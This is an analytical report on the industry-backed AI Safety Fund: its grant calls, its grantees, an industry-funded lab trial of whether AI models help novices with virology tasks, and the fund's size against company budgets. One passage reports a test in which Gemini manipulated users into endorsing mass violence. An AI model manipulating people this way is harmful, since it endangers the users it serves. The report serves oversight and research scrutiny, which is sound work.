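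All three calls were open to universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission. No project could last more than a year. The expected grant for biosecurity and cybersecurity was $350,000 to $600,000. Meridian Prime hoped to fund eight to ten projects across those two topics, or more if the proposals were good enough. Grants under the third call could not exceed $500,000. The fund might also pass strong proposals on to other philanthropists if the applicants agreed.

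Cybersecurity and agent projects had to focus on frontier models and their deployed versions. In the first two calls, Meridian Prime linked the term "frontier models" to the Forum's definition, so the companies' industry body in effect set the limits on what applicants could study. The biosecurity call also allowed work on applications of frontier models or on "relevant tools", such as biological design software. This exception was sensible, because such software can be risky without being a general-purpose model, but it fit poorly with the same call's scoring criteria, which required the research to apply directly to frontier models.

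### How proposals were to be scored

Evaluators were to judge every proposal on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Meridian Prime published no weights, so applicants could not tell whether a strong plan for sharing results would make up for having few publications.

Meridian Prime told biosecurity applicants that, in judging impact, evaluators would consider whether others could apply the results "in real-world settings". Developers are the most obvious users of a test of an AI model, so this criterion favoured work they could use, though it did not require their approval.

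The peer review criterion required applicants to explain how they would get comments from other researchers and how the wider scientific community would validate their findings. This helps protect results from a funder's influence because it brings in people the funder does not pay. The qualifications criterion covered degrees, publications and earlier work on AI safety. Newcomers could still apply if their project was well defined, preferably with named advisers who knew the subject. The equity criterion covered diversity among researchers, not studies of how AI affects disadvantaged groups.

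None of the eight concerned an applicant's independence from the AI companies. The fund addressed that separately, through its conflict-of-interest policy and a promise in all three calls that criticism of the donors would not rule out a grant.

### The eleven grantees

The Forum named the winners on 11 December 2025. It did not say which call each had answered, so the grouping below is based on the project titles.

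| Probable call | Grantee | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of protein mimetic biothreats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | AI-driven experimental design: benchmarks for responsible innovation |
| Biosecurity or AI agents | SecureBio | Evaluations of agents' execution of tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
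| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | ICS benchmark and human uplift study |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risk evaluations of AI agents that can operate computers |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Black box scheming monitors for frontier AI agents |
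| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Scalable, decentralized oversight for multi-agent networks |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The emergent role of sanctioning in regulating multi-agent systems |
| Unclear | FAR.AI | Quantifying the safety-adversary gap in large language models |

In Apollo's title, "scheming" means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its users or developers did not intend. In Nemesys's, "ICS" presumably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories.

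Seven of the eleven project titles describe a benchmark, a red-teaming method or some other test. Caltech, Apollo and the Institute for Decentralized AI set out to build tools for detection or oversight, and the Toronto project analyzes how AI agents behave in groups. No title mentions unlearning or tamper resistance, the two topics in the biosecurity call that involved changing the models.

No title mentions synthetic content either, although the Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists it among the risks that the second round addresses. One of the agent projects may include work on watermarking, or the Forum may have copied the list from the subjects of the calls.

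The second round awarded $5.2 million to 11 projects, an average of about $473,000 each. That average was well within the limits and about 40 per cent higher than in the first round. The Frontier Model Forum chose from more than 100 proposals, so fewer than 11 per cent succeeded. If the unsuccessful applicants asked for similar sums, requests totalled more than $45 million, about nine times the amount awarded.

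In the annual report, the Frontier Model Forum says that it "awarded" the second round itself, in November 2025. This makes the Forum responsible for the final decision on who received grants, though Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before the institute closed.

The announcement came nearly eleven months after the January deadline for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and more than ten months after the deadline for agents. Meridian's collapse explains much of the delay, which was still harmful in a field that moves this fast. A researcher who wrote a proposal in January 2025 and started a one-year project when the money came would finish around the end of 2026. By then, the models she planned to study would probably no longer count as frontier models under the Forum's rolling definition. The harm depends on the type of study, since it is fairly easy to run a benchmark on a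 newer model but hard to restart an uplift study whose participants have already used an older one.

For the same reason, it is early to judge what the second round has produced. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, whose latest entry is dated 31 July 2026, has no notice of results from the eleven projects, most of which would still have been under way then.

### Grantees who were funded twice

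SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received money in both rounds. There is an innocent explanation, since few organisations can build a credible test of dangerous biological knowledge, both had delivered a finished product by early 2025, and the scoring criteria included a record of relevant work. But the pattern also shows how an invitation to one round can help an organisation in a later open competition. By the time the Forum made its decisions, it had publicised both organisations as successes in June, and both could cite work that the fund had paid for. The other nine of the eleven places went to organisations that the Forum has not named as earlier recipients.

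SecureBio may have received more than the two announced grants. Mueller and Donoughe write of "multiple grants" from the Frontier Model Forum during 2025, for AI agent research, operational security work and follow-ups to earlier pilots. Only the agent research matches SecureBio's entry in the list of eleven. The other grants may have come from the fund's remaining money or from the Forum's own budget, since the Forum's annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" separately from the fund. In the same report, the executive director writes that more than $10 million was allocated through the fund, which is roughly $800,000 or more above the sum of the two rounds. Unannounced grants, administrative costs or loose rounding could each explain the gap.

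Mueller and Donoughe also describe two benchmarks for AI agents that SecureBio worked on in 2025. On one, agents were increasingly able to carry out tasks relevant to biosecurity. On the other, they could operate protein design software but were inconsistent over a long series of steps. SecureBio's second-round grant is for work on a similar subject, but it probably contributed little to these results, because the Forum didn't make its awards until November of that year.

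### What the calls left out

All 15 topics in Meridian Prime's three calls concern what an AI system might do or how to control it. Meridian Prime did not ask for research on the companies, such as whether they keep their safety commitments or what happens inside a company when a test goes badly. Nor did it ask about the effects of AI on jobs and working conditions, or about harm to people already using released products, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some topics came close, since the request on watermarks mentioned privacy and fairness, and the calls also covered phishing, a present-day crime. But Meridian Prime asked whether a model can produce a convincing phishing message, not how many people such messages have cheated.

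Several of the funded projects could badly embarrass the donors, so a wish to avoid bad news does not explain the omissions. If the Illinois team found that a leading company's agent could break into computer systems unaided, the result would make headlines. The companies were prepared to pay for such findings about their products, but the calls for proposals were much less suited to findings about how the companies behave as businesses.

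The topics also closely match the Forum's own priorities. In the August 2024 update, three months before the first calls, the Frontier Model Forum listed biology and cybersecurity among its main areas of work. This might reflect influence or, equally, agreement, since many people with no stake in the companies regard the same two dangers as the most urgent. Of the nine works Meridian Prime recommended in the biosecurity call, one came from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, and seven from outside researchers and institutes, which suggests a mixture of influence and agreement.

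A good reply to the complaint about omissions is that a small fund has to specialise. Five million dollars spread across every harm that people attribute to AI would have paid for one or two projects on each. The companies' staff also know things about biosecurity and cybersecurity that other funders do not. An economist studying layoffs has less need of a technology company's help and good reason to prefer someone else's money.

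Meridian Prime also presented its topics as examples and welcomed proposals on others, but only for technical research on relevant topics "within this domain", as the biosecurity call put it. A study of employment or of corporate promises therefore did not fit any of the calls. The invitation to propose other topics seems to have been sincere, since Caltech won a grant for a detector for biological threats that does not closely match any of the six biosecurity topics.

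## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Few experiments had tested this in a laboratory, and most of those were very small or short. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

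The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, which tested models made by three of its founding members. The paper describes the donors' role in more detail than the public notices about the AI Safety Fund do, so it is useful for judging what industry money can influence.

### Who paid

Hong and colleagues thank three funders: the Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, works at METR. How the funders split the cost is not public.

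No public record shows whether the Frontier Model Forum's share of the trial's funding came from the AI Safety Fund. In its June 2025 notice, the Forum credited the fund with the two biology benchmarks but wrote that the Forum was funding the trial "together with Sentinel Bio". That wording suggests the money was direct funding, which the Forum reports separately from the fund.

Weaker evidence points the other way. The notice gives the fund's email address for enquiries, and Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, could be one of the ten first-round recipients that the Forum does not list on its pages.

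### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were in a biological field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

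The participants attempted five tasks. Three formed the core of a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Active Site used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself, and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that their products did not combine into anything dangerous. The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise at the start and a measurement of RNA at the end.

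Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment, and they could make unlimited attempts. Staff gave them safety training but no other laboratory instruction. Everyone also took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums, but Active Site blocked AI tools on that group's devices. It also stopped both groups from posting on forums or sending messages, so that nobody could ask a human expert. A real attacker would face no such restriction, so it may have made the models look more useful than they would be to someone who could get the same advice from a person.

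The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Running the trial this way probably required the companies' cooperation as well as the Forum's money.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two coordinators who had no part in the design or analysis collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together before assessment. Active Site filed the trial's main outcome and planned test with a registry before participants began. It registered a full analysis plan after the trial had started, but before the analysts learned who had been in which group.

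The researchers changed some of the rules during and after the trial. On the second day, they lowered the accuracy required to move on from pipetting because so few people were passing. After the trial, they lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original one. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made all these changes while blind to group assignments, so they could not have known which group the changes would help.

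### What the trial found

Four people with AI models and five without them completed all three core tasks. The table takes success rates from Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and more exact figures and P values from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
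| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The P values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the models' favour. None of the differences was significant at the 0.05 threshold Hong and colleagues had set. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the models hindered novices, would roughly double the P value for cell culture.

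There is still decent evidence that the models helped with cell culture. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker evidence because excluding dropouts partly undoes the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes.

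To get more from the sparse data, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help probably raised the success rate somewhat. It may have slightly lowered it, but is unlikely to have nearly tripled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

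People with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few able participants can raise the figures for several steps at once.

Models clearly help novices with written biology tasks but had only a small effect at the bench, and how people used them may be part of the reason. About 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while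 people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why the trial could have missed a real benefit

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, a gap that large would give a statistically significant result nine times out of ten.

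Only five people in the internet group, or 6.6 per cent, finished. A model that doubled the odds of success would raise completion to about 12 per cent, or nine or ten people. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in four.

The trial is evidence against a very large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher, and even the upper end is far below the 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for. They conclude that models from mid-2025 did not "substantially increase" completion. This is fair, but the trial does not prove that AI is no help to novices.

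Low statistical power is especially suspect in an industry-funded study because it makes a finding of no significant effect more likely, which an AI company would usually prefer. A donor who wanted that result could press for tasks that hardly anyone can finish. Outsiders also expected far more people to succeed than did, which is the best evidence that this did not happen.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models would finish. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in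 between. Virologists should have been the first to see if the tasks were too hard for beginners, so their high forecasts suggest that this was not obvious.

Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change is about right for a trial with so little statistical power. But the companies helped pay for the study, and it made their products look somewhat safer to experts, so it matters how much say the donors had.

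### What the donors could influence

According to Hong and colleagues, Active Site consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security also advised on the design, then assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board.

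The Frontier Model Forum had described the arrangement differently in June 2025. It promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results first, and that this review would determine whether and when they were released. It did not mention that it would have a seat on the board. Active Site lists the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, as one of the board's ten members.

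A board that includes two of the donors is not independent of them in the ordinary sense. The other eight members could presumably outvote the donors' representatives, but the paper does not explain how the board made decisions or whether it asked for changes. An information-hazard review made sense for a trial like this, but there was much less reason for a donor to take part in it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio could have advised on the design and stayed out of the decision to publish without reducing safety.

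The paper came out about six months after the trial ended, and it includes the evidence that models helped with cell culture and intermediate steps. This is mildly reassuring about the board's independence. But the companies could easily accept the main finding, so the board never faced a hard choice between publishing and protecting the donors. A finding that models had tripled the completion rate would have tested its independence much better.

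Hong and colleagues also thank 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and two of the Forum, for help with "study design and operations". They do not specify who did what. Some of the help may have been technical, such as arranging access to models without filters. Advice on the design is a more sensitive matter, because many reasonable choices could have changed the result. For example, Hong and colleagues suspect that using models well takes more skill than participants gained in the four-hour course and the weeks that followed. Longer training might have produced a larger effect. There is no sign that company staff argued for a short course, but a donor's advice could affect such a decision without anyone noticing.

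The authors declare no competing interests. Such declarations usually concern the authors' own money and ties, and the paper discloses the funders and their board seats elsewhere, so the declaration is not misleading in itself. But a reader who checked only that line would not learn that the industry body of the companies whose models were tested paid for part of the work.

The trial's procedure protected the results much better than the advisory board did. Active Site had registered the main outcome, so nobody could quietly replace it with a more convenient one. The statistician who assigned the groups used a public source of random numbers, and the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. A donor who wanted a different completion rate would have had to corrupt several people who were working blind. The analysis plan and the code are public, so outsiders can compare what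 the researchers intended with what they did.

The committee that decided who had attended enough sessions to count as a full participant also did not know which group each person was in. One of its three members, Jasper Götting, is on the team at SecureBio, a grantee of the AI Safety Fund. He had little opportunity to favor anyone, but his role reflects how few specialists the field has and how many of them have ties to the same donors.

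None of these procedures covers the choices made before registration: whom to study, how hard to make the tasks, how long to run them, and which models to include. Active Site left out models from companies such as xAI, saying that the three it chose performed best on biology benchmarks. That is a sensible reason, but the choice meant that every model in the trial came from a founder of the Forum.

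Registration also leaves researchers free to choose what to emphasise afterwards. Hong and colleagues seem to have used that freedom in a way that was inconvenient for the donors. They could have reported only that their main outcome showed no significant difference, but they added the pooled estimate and the analysis of steps, both of which suggest that the models helped.

### Novices or experts

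The most serious objection to the trial is that it studied novices rather than experts. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so models may help experts cause harm well before they do much for novices. Past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. If companies wait for a novice to succeed before they tighten safeguards, they may act too late.

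There is still a reasonable case for starting with novices. They vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small improvement in their abilities could add many potential attackers. The team behind the fund's bacterial benchmark likewise argued that people with little skill have more to gain from a model. Novices are also easier to study because two groups of them start at roughly the same level, whereas experts can range from a new postdoc to a professor with twenty years in virology. Researchers could account for these differences by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it.

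Righetti accepts much of the objection. In his lessons from the trial, which METR published in February 2026, he writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat. He adds that many of the important remaining studies, such as tests of whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapon designs, will be substantially harder to run, and he wants researchers to start piloting them now. The focus on novices limits what the trial can show about risk, but it is poor evidence of the donors' influence because there were enough scientific and practical reasons to choose it.

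The trial also left out parts of an attacker's work. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a participant who succeeded could have made a virus unaided. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because people will get better at using models and developers will build specialised tools on top of them.

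### The 2026 reanalysis

A common explanation for the novices' failure in the trial was that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that the models' mistakes also contributed to the failure.

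In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before assembling them. Choosing the pieces requires analyzing genetic sequences but no manual skill. According to the original coding, 56 people in the group with AI models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, just 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original coding implied. The rate may be lower, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the bench.

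The difference matters for forecasting because developers can fix bad advice, while better text from a model might do little for poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. They expect that a trial with such models could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

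SecureBio receives grants from the Forum, has AI developers as clients, and helped design and run the trial, so it is hardly a detached critic. Yet its staff published a reading of the data that is less comfortable for the companies than the original one. They could do this because Active Site had kept detailed records and shared them, a practice that is a useful check on any donor's influence over how people interpret a result.

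### The repeat in 2026

The trial also shows how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and more had followed by the time the paper appeared. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what developers think they mean. He suggests AI companies could pay for them jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Joint company funding would raise the same questions about board seats and design advice as the first trial did.

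Active Site has begun to repeat the trial. In a job advert titled *Research Protocol Technician*, it sought people with less than two weeks of laboratory experience to work on similar tasks, with or without AI, from 26 June to 21 August 2026. In a second advert with the same title, it recruited another group for 24 September to 20 November, asking only for "limited" experience. The looser rule could raise completion rates both with and without AI, which would help with statistical power but make comparison with the 2025 trial less exact.

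As of early December 2026, Active Site had not published results from either group. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a training programme in AI safety research, promises fellows a "rich dataset" from the new study, with chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. The adverts do not name the funders.

After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7 per cent for the group with models in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. If they are right and the new study is about the same size, it will have the same trouble detecting a moderate effect. The forecast may be too low, because there is evidence that newer models give better advice. If 25 per cent of people with models succeeded and only 5 per cent of those without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

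Active Site is also starting to work with more experienced people. In another advert, *Molecular Biology Associate*, it sought people with at least three months of DNA cloning research experience to use AI tools such as Claude Code for 12 or 16 weeks in autumn 2026. This begins to address the objection about experts, although three months' experience is still modest. The advert doesn't mention a group working without AI. Unless Active Site has another source of comparison, the project could show what these people achieve with a model but not how much the model helped.

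## How large the fund is beside company budgets and research costs

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16,956 million, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is about $184 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in as much as the whole $10 million AI Safety Fund every 78 minutes.

The table repeats the calculation for the other founders, using the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for Google. Alphabet's revenue comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its capital spending, which is what it pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips, comes from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Microsoft's figures come from its earnings release *FY27 Q1* and Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue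 surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). OpenAI's revenue is a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | Amount | Per day | Time to reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, revenue | $127.58 billion | $1,387 million | 10 minutes |
| Microsoft, revenue | $92.3 billion | $1,003 million | 14 minutes |
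| Anthropic, revenue | $16.96 billion | $184 million | 78 minutes |
| OpenAI, revenue | $10 billion | $109 million | 132 minutes |
| Alphabet, capital spending | $51.36 billion | $558 million | 26 minutes |
| Microsoft, capital spending | $45.2 billion | $491 million | 29 minutes |

Together the four companies took in about $247 billion, or $10 million roughly every five minutes. The total includes some money twice because the companies buy from one another. For example, Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

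These comparisons are a little unfair to the companies, which contributed only part of the $10 million and pledged their share in 2023, when the two AI startups among them were far smaller. OpenAI's nonprofit parent seems to have paid its $1 million in 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The gift equalled about two hours and twenty minutes of that year's revenue, and the whole fund about a day.

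Anthropic has grown even faster. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was $1,382 million, and it took 16 hours to take in $10 million. A year later it took 78 minutes. The only sign that the fund has grown since 2023 is that the Forum describes it, without explanation, as a $12 million initiative. Anthropic would take in that amount in 94 minutes.

The companies' investment plans are larger still. *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected to make $190 billion of capital investments in calendar 2026. An accounting change lowers the figure to about $175 billion without altering the plans. At that rate, Microsoft spends $10 million, the size of the fund, every half hour. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The part promised to Google's cloud rose by $6.8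 billion, or 680 times the fund, in the week between Anthropic's first share-sale filing and the amended one.

### Research and safety budgets

The companies' research spending is harder to find, and the share that goes to safety is harder still. Zitron (2026), who saw audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. The fund equals a little over two and a half hours of that spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's expense for computing and infrastructure at $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, and the fund equals just under five hours of that. Neither figure is a research budget, because OpenAI's covers the whole business and an AI company needs computers to serve its customers as well as to train new models.

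Xinhua's report on Alphabet, Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) contain no figure for safety research. A company would have trouble producing one, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product development. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot compare what a company spends on studying its own models' dangers with what it gives others to do so. As a hypothetical guide to scale, 1 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 would be $175 million, more than 17 times the fund.

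In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of $2 billion, 200 times the size of the fund, for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. Nolan does not say which causes the donations support, so it is unclear how much, if any, will reach safety researchers. If 1 per cent did, they would receive $20 million, twice what the four companies and their philanthropic partners announced together in 2023.

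### Funders outside the companies

Philanthropists also pay for outside safety research, and their budgets are a more useful comparison than a technology company's sales. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran the largest of the programmes compared here. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, a rate that would use up the AI Safety Fund's $10 million in about five and a half weeks. Individual grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million, so one large grant could match the fund's entire second round.

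The $40 million was planned spending for one programme, not a yearly total, and most of it was for different work from the fund's. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, mainly about whether AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them and how to detect or prevent this. The programme overlapped partly with the fund, as both sought ways to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for better capability evaluations, the fund's main focus, which the $40 million did not cover.

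The Foresight Institute, a much smaller nonprofit, has been awarding $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to somewhat over $300,000, according to its *Secure AI Grant* page. Like the AI Safety Fund, it funds automated red teaming and research on groups of AI agents. It also funds forecasting and neurotechnology. According to the same page, the programme's focus is shifting and it will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round, so the yearly amount may have changed.

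The AI Safety Fund has awarded at least $9.2 million in the three years since its launch, or about $3 million a year. Although four of the world's richest technology companies back it, the fund has given less each year than the Foresight Institute's programme did.

Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, makes grants on a similar scale to the fund. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totalling $1,164,600. Three, worth $763,000, support evaluations or make their results easier to compare. The other two pay for policy work, which Meridian Prime's calls did not cover. One supports a British think tank's campaign to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, and the other supports coordination among about 130 organisations.

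The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which also won a place in the fund's second round. The money is for building tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for use by the European Union's AI Office. In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when testers made it directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A funder has an interest in making its grantee look effective, but if the account is right, an outside test led Google to change a product that about a billion people use.

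Schmidt Sciences is less useful for comparison, because it is one of the AI Safety Fund's own donors.

### What the money buys

In his lessons from the novice trial, published by METR, Luca Righetti estimates that SecureBio's benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $0.4 million. He gives costs of $1.9 million for the trial itself and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The table shows how many projects at each cost the fund could have paid for with its original $10 million, and how many it could pay for with $2.8 million, the most it can have left.

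| Research | Cost | From $10 million | From $2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million (estimate) | 25 | 7 |
| Novice trial | $1.9 million | 5 | 1 |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | 3 | 0 |

Benchmarks cost more over time than the purchase prices in this table suggest. Developers can rerun one on each new model at little cost, but Righetti points out that models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks within months. Someone then has to pay for a harder benchmark, which brings the yearly cost of keeping a useful one closer to that of a trial.

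The 2025 trial, with 153 participants, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula gives roughly 630 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one, assuming the same success rate in the internet group. The 2025 trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial of 630 would cost about $7.8 million at the same rate. The real cost would probably be lower, because researchers design the tasks and obtain ethical approval only once. Even so, the fund could perhaps have paid for only one or two trials large enough to reliably detect a moderate effect, compared with five the size of the 2025 trial.

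### Is the sum a token?

The companies chose the size of the fund and could have afforded a larger one. Its $10 million is a token amount beside $247 billion of quarterly revenue. Two of the companies are losing money: OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $10.9 billion, according to Landymore, and Anthropic's was $567 million. But Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $10 million is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of that.

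However, revenue is a poor guide to how much money the research can use. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but that growth didn't make a virology benchmark more expensive. Few laboratory experiments have tested how much AI helps novices, and $10 million would have paid for five more on the scale of the 2025 trial, which would have greatly strengthened the evidence.

A shortage of people might also have limited what more money could achieve. Righetti argues that the main barrier to further trials is a lack of talent, especially people who can run a complicated operation, and that cost matters less. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Open Philanthropy's experience is consistent with this, because it had money to spend well beyond its $40 million if enough good applications came in.

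The AI Safety Fund turned down most applicants in its second round, and it seems unlikely that all of them were weak, which suggests that a shortage of money also limited research. Money may have limited some kinds of work and a shortage of capable researchers others, since far more people can build a benchmark or study how AI agents behave than can run a laboratory trial with 153 beginners. A fund of $100 million would probably have paid for many more benchmarks and only a few more trials, at least at first.

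Funders can also help create the talent they lack. Righetti wants funders and researchers to pool their efforts and build permanent teams, which is hard to do with grants like the fund's second-round ones, which last a year at most. The two trials a year that he proposes would cost $3.8 million at the 2025 price, so the fund's original $10 million would have covered about two years and seven months. If the four founders split the cost equally, each would pay $950,000 a year, which Anthropic takes in every seven and a half minutes. Modest yearly funding would be worth more to this kind of research than a large one-time payment.

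A small fund can also matter a great deal in a narrow field. Testing for dangerous biological knowledge is one such field, with few qualified teams, and a few million dollars can determine which of them grow and what they work on next. The virology benchmark cost about as much as one typical grant from the fund, yet it got attention in Congress. The same money makes little difference in AI safety research as a whole, where Open Philanthropy planned to spend four times the fund's total in five months.

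This makes it hard to argue both that the fund is too small to matter and that it lets the companies steer research. In biosecurity, the fund is large enough to do real good and therefore to steer research, but in most other areas it is too small to do either.

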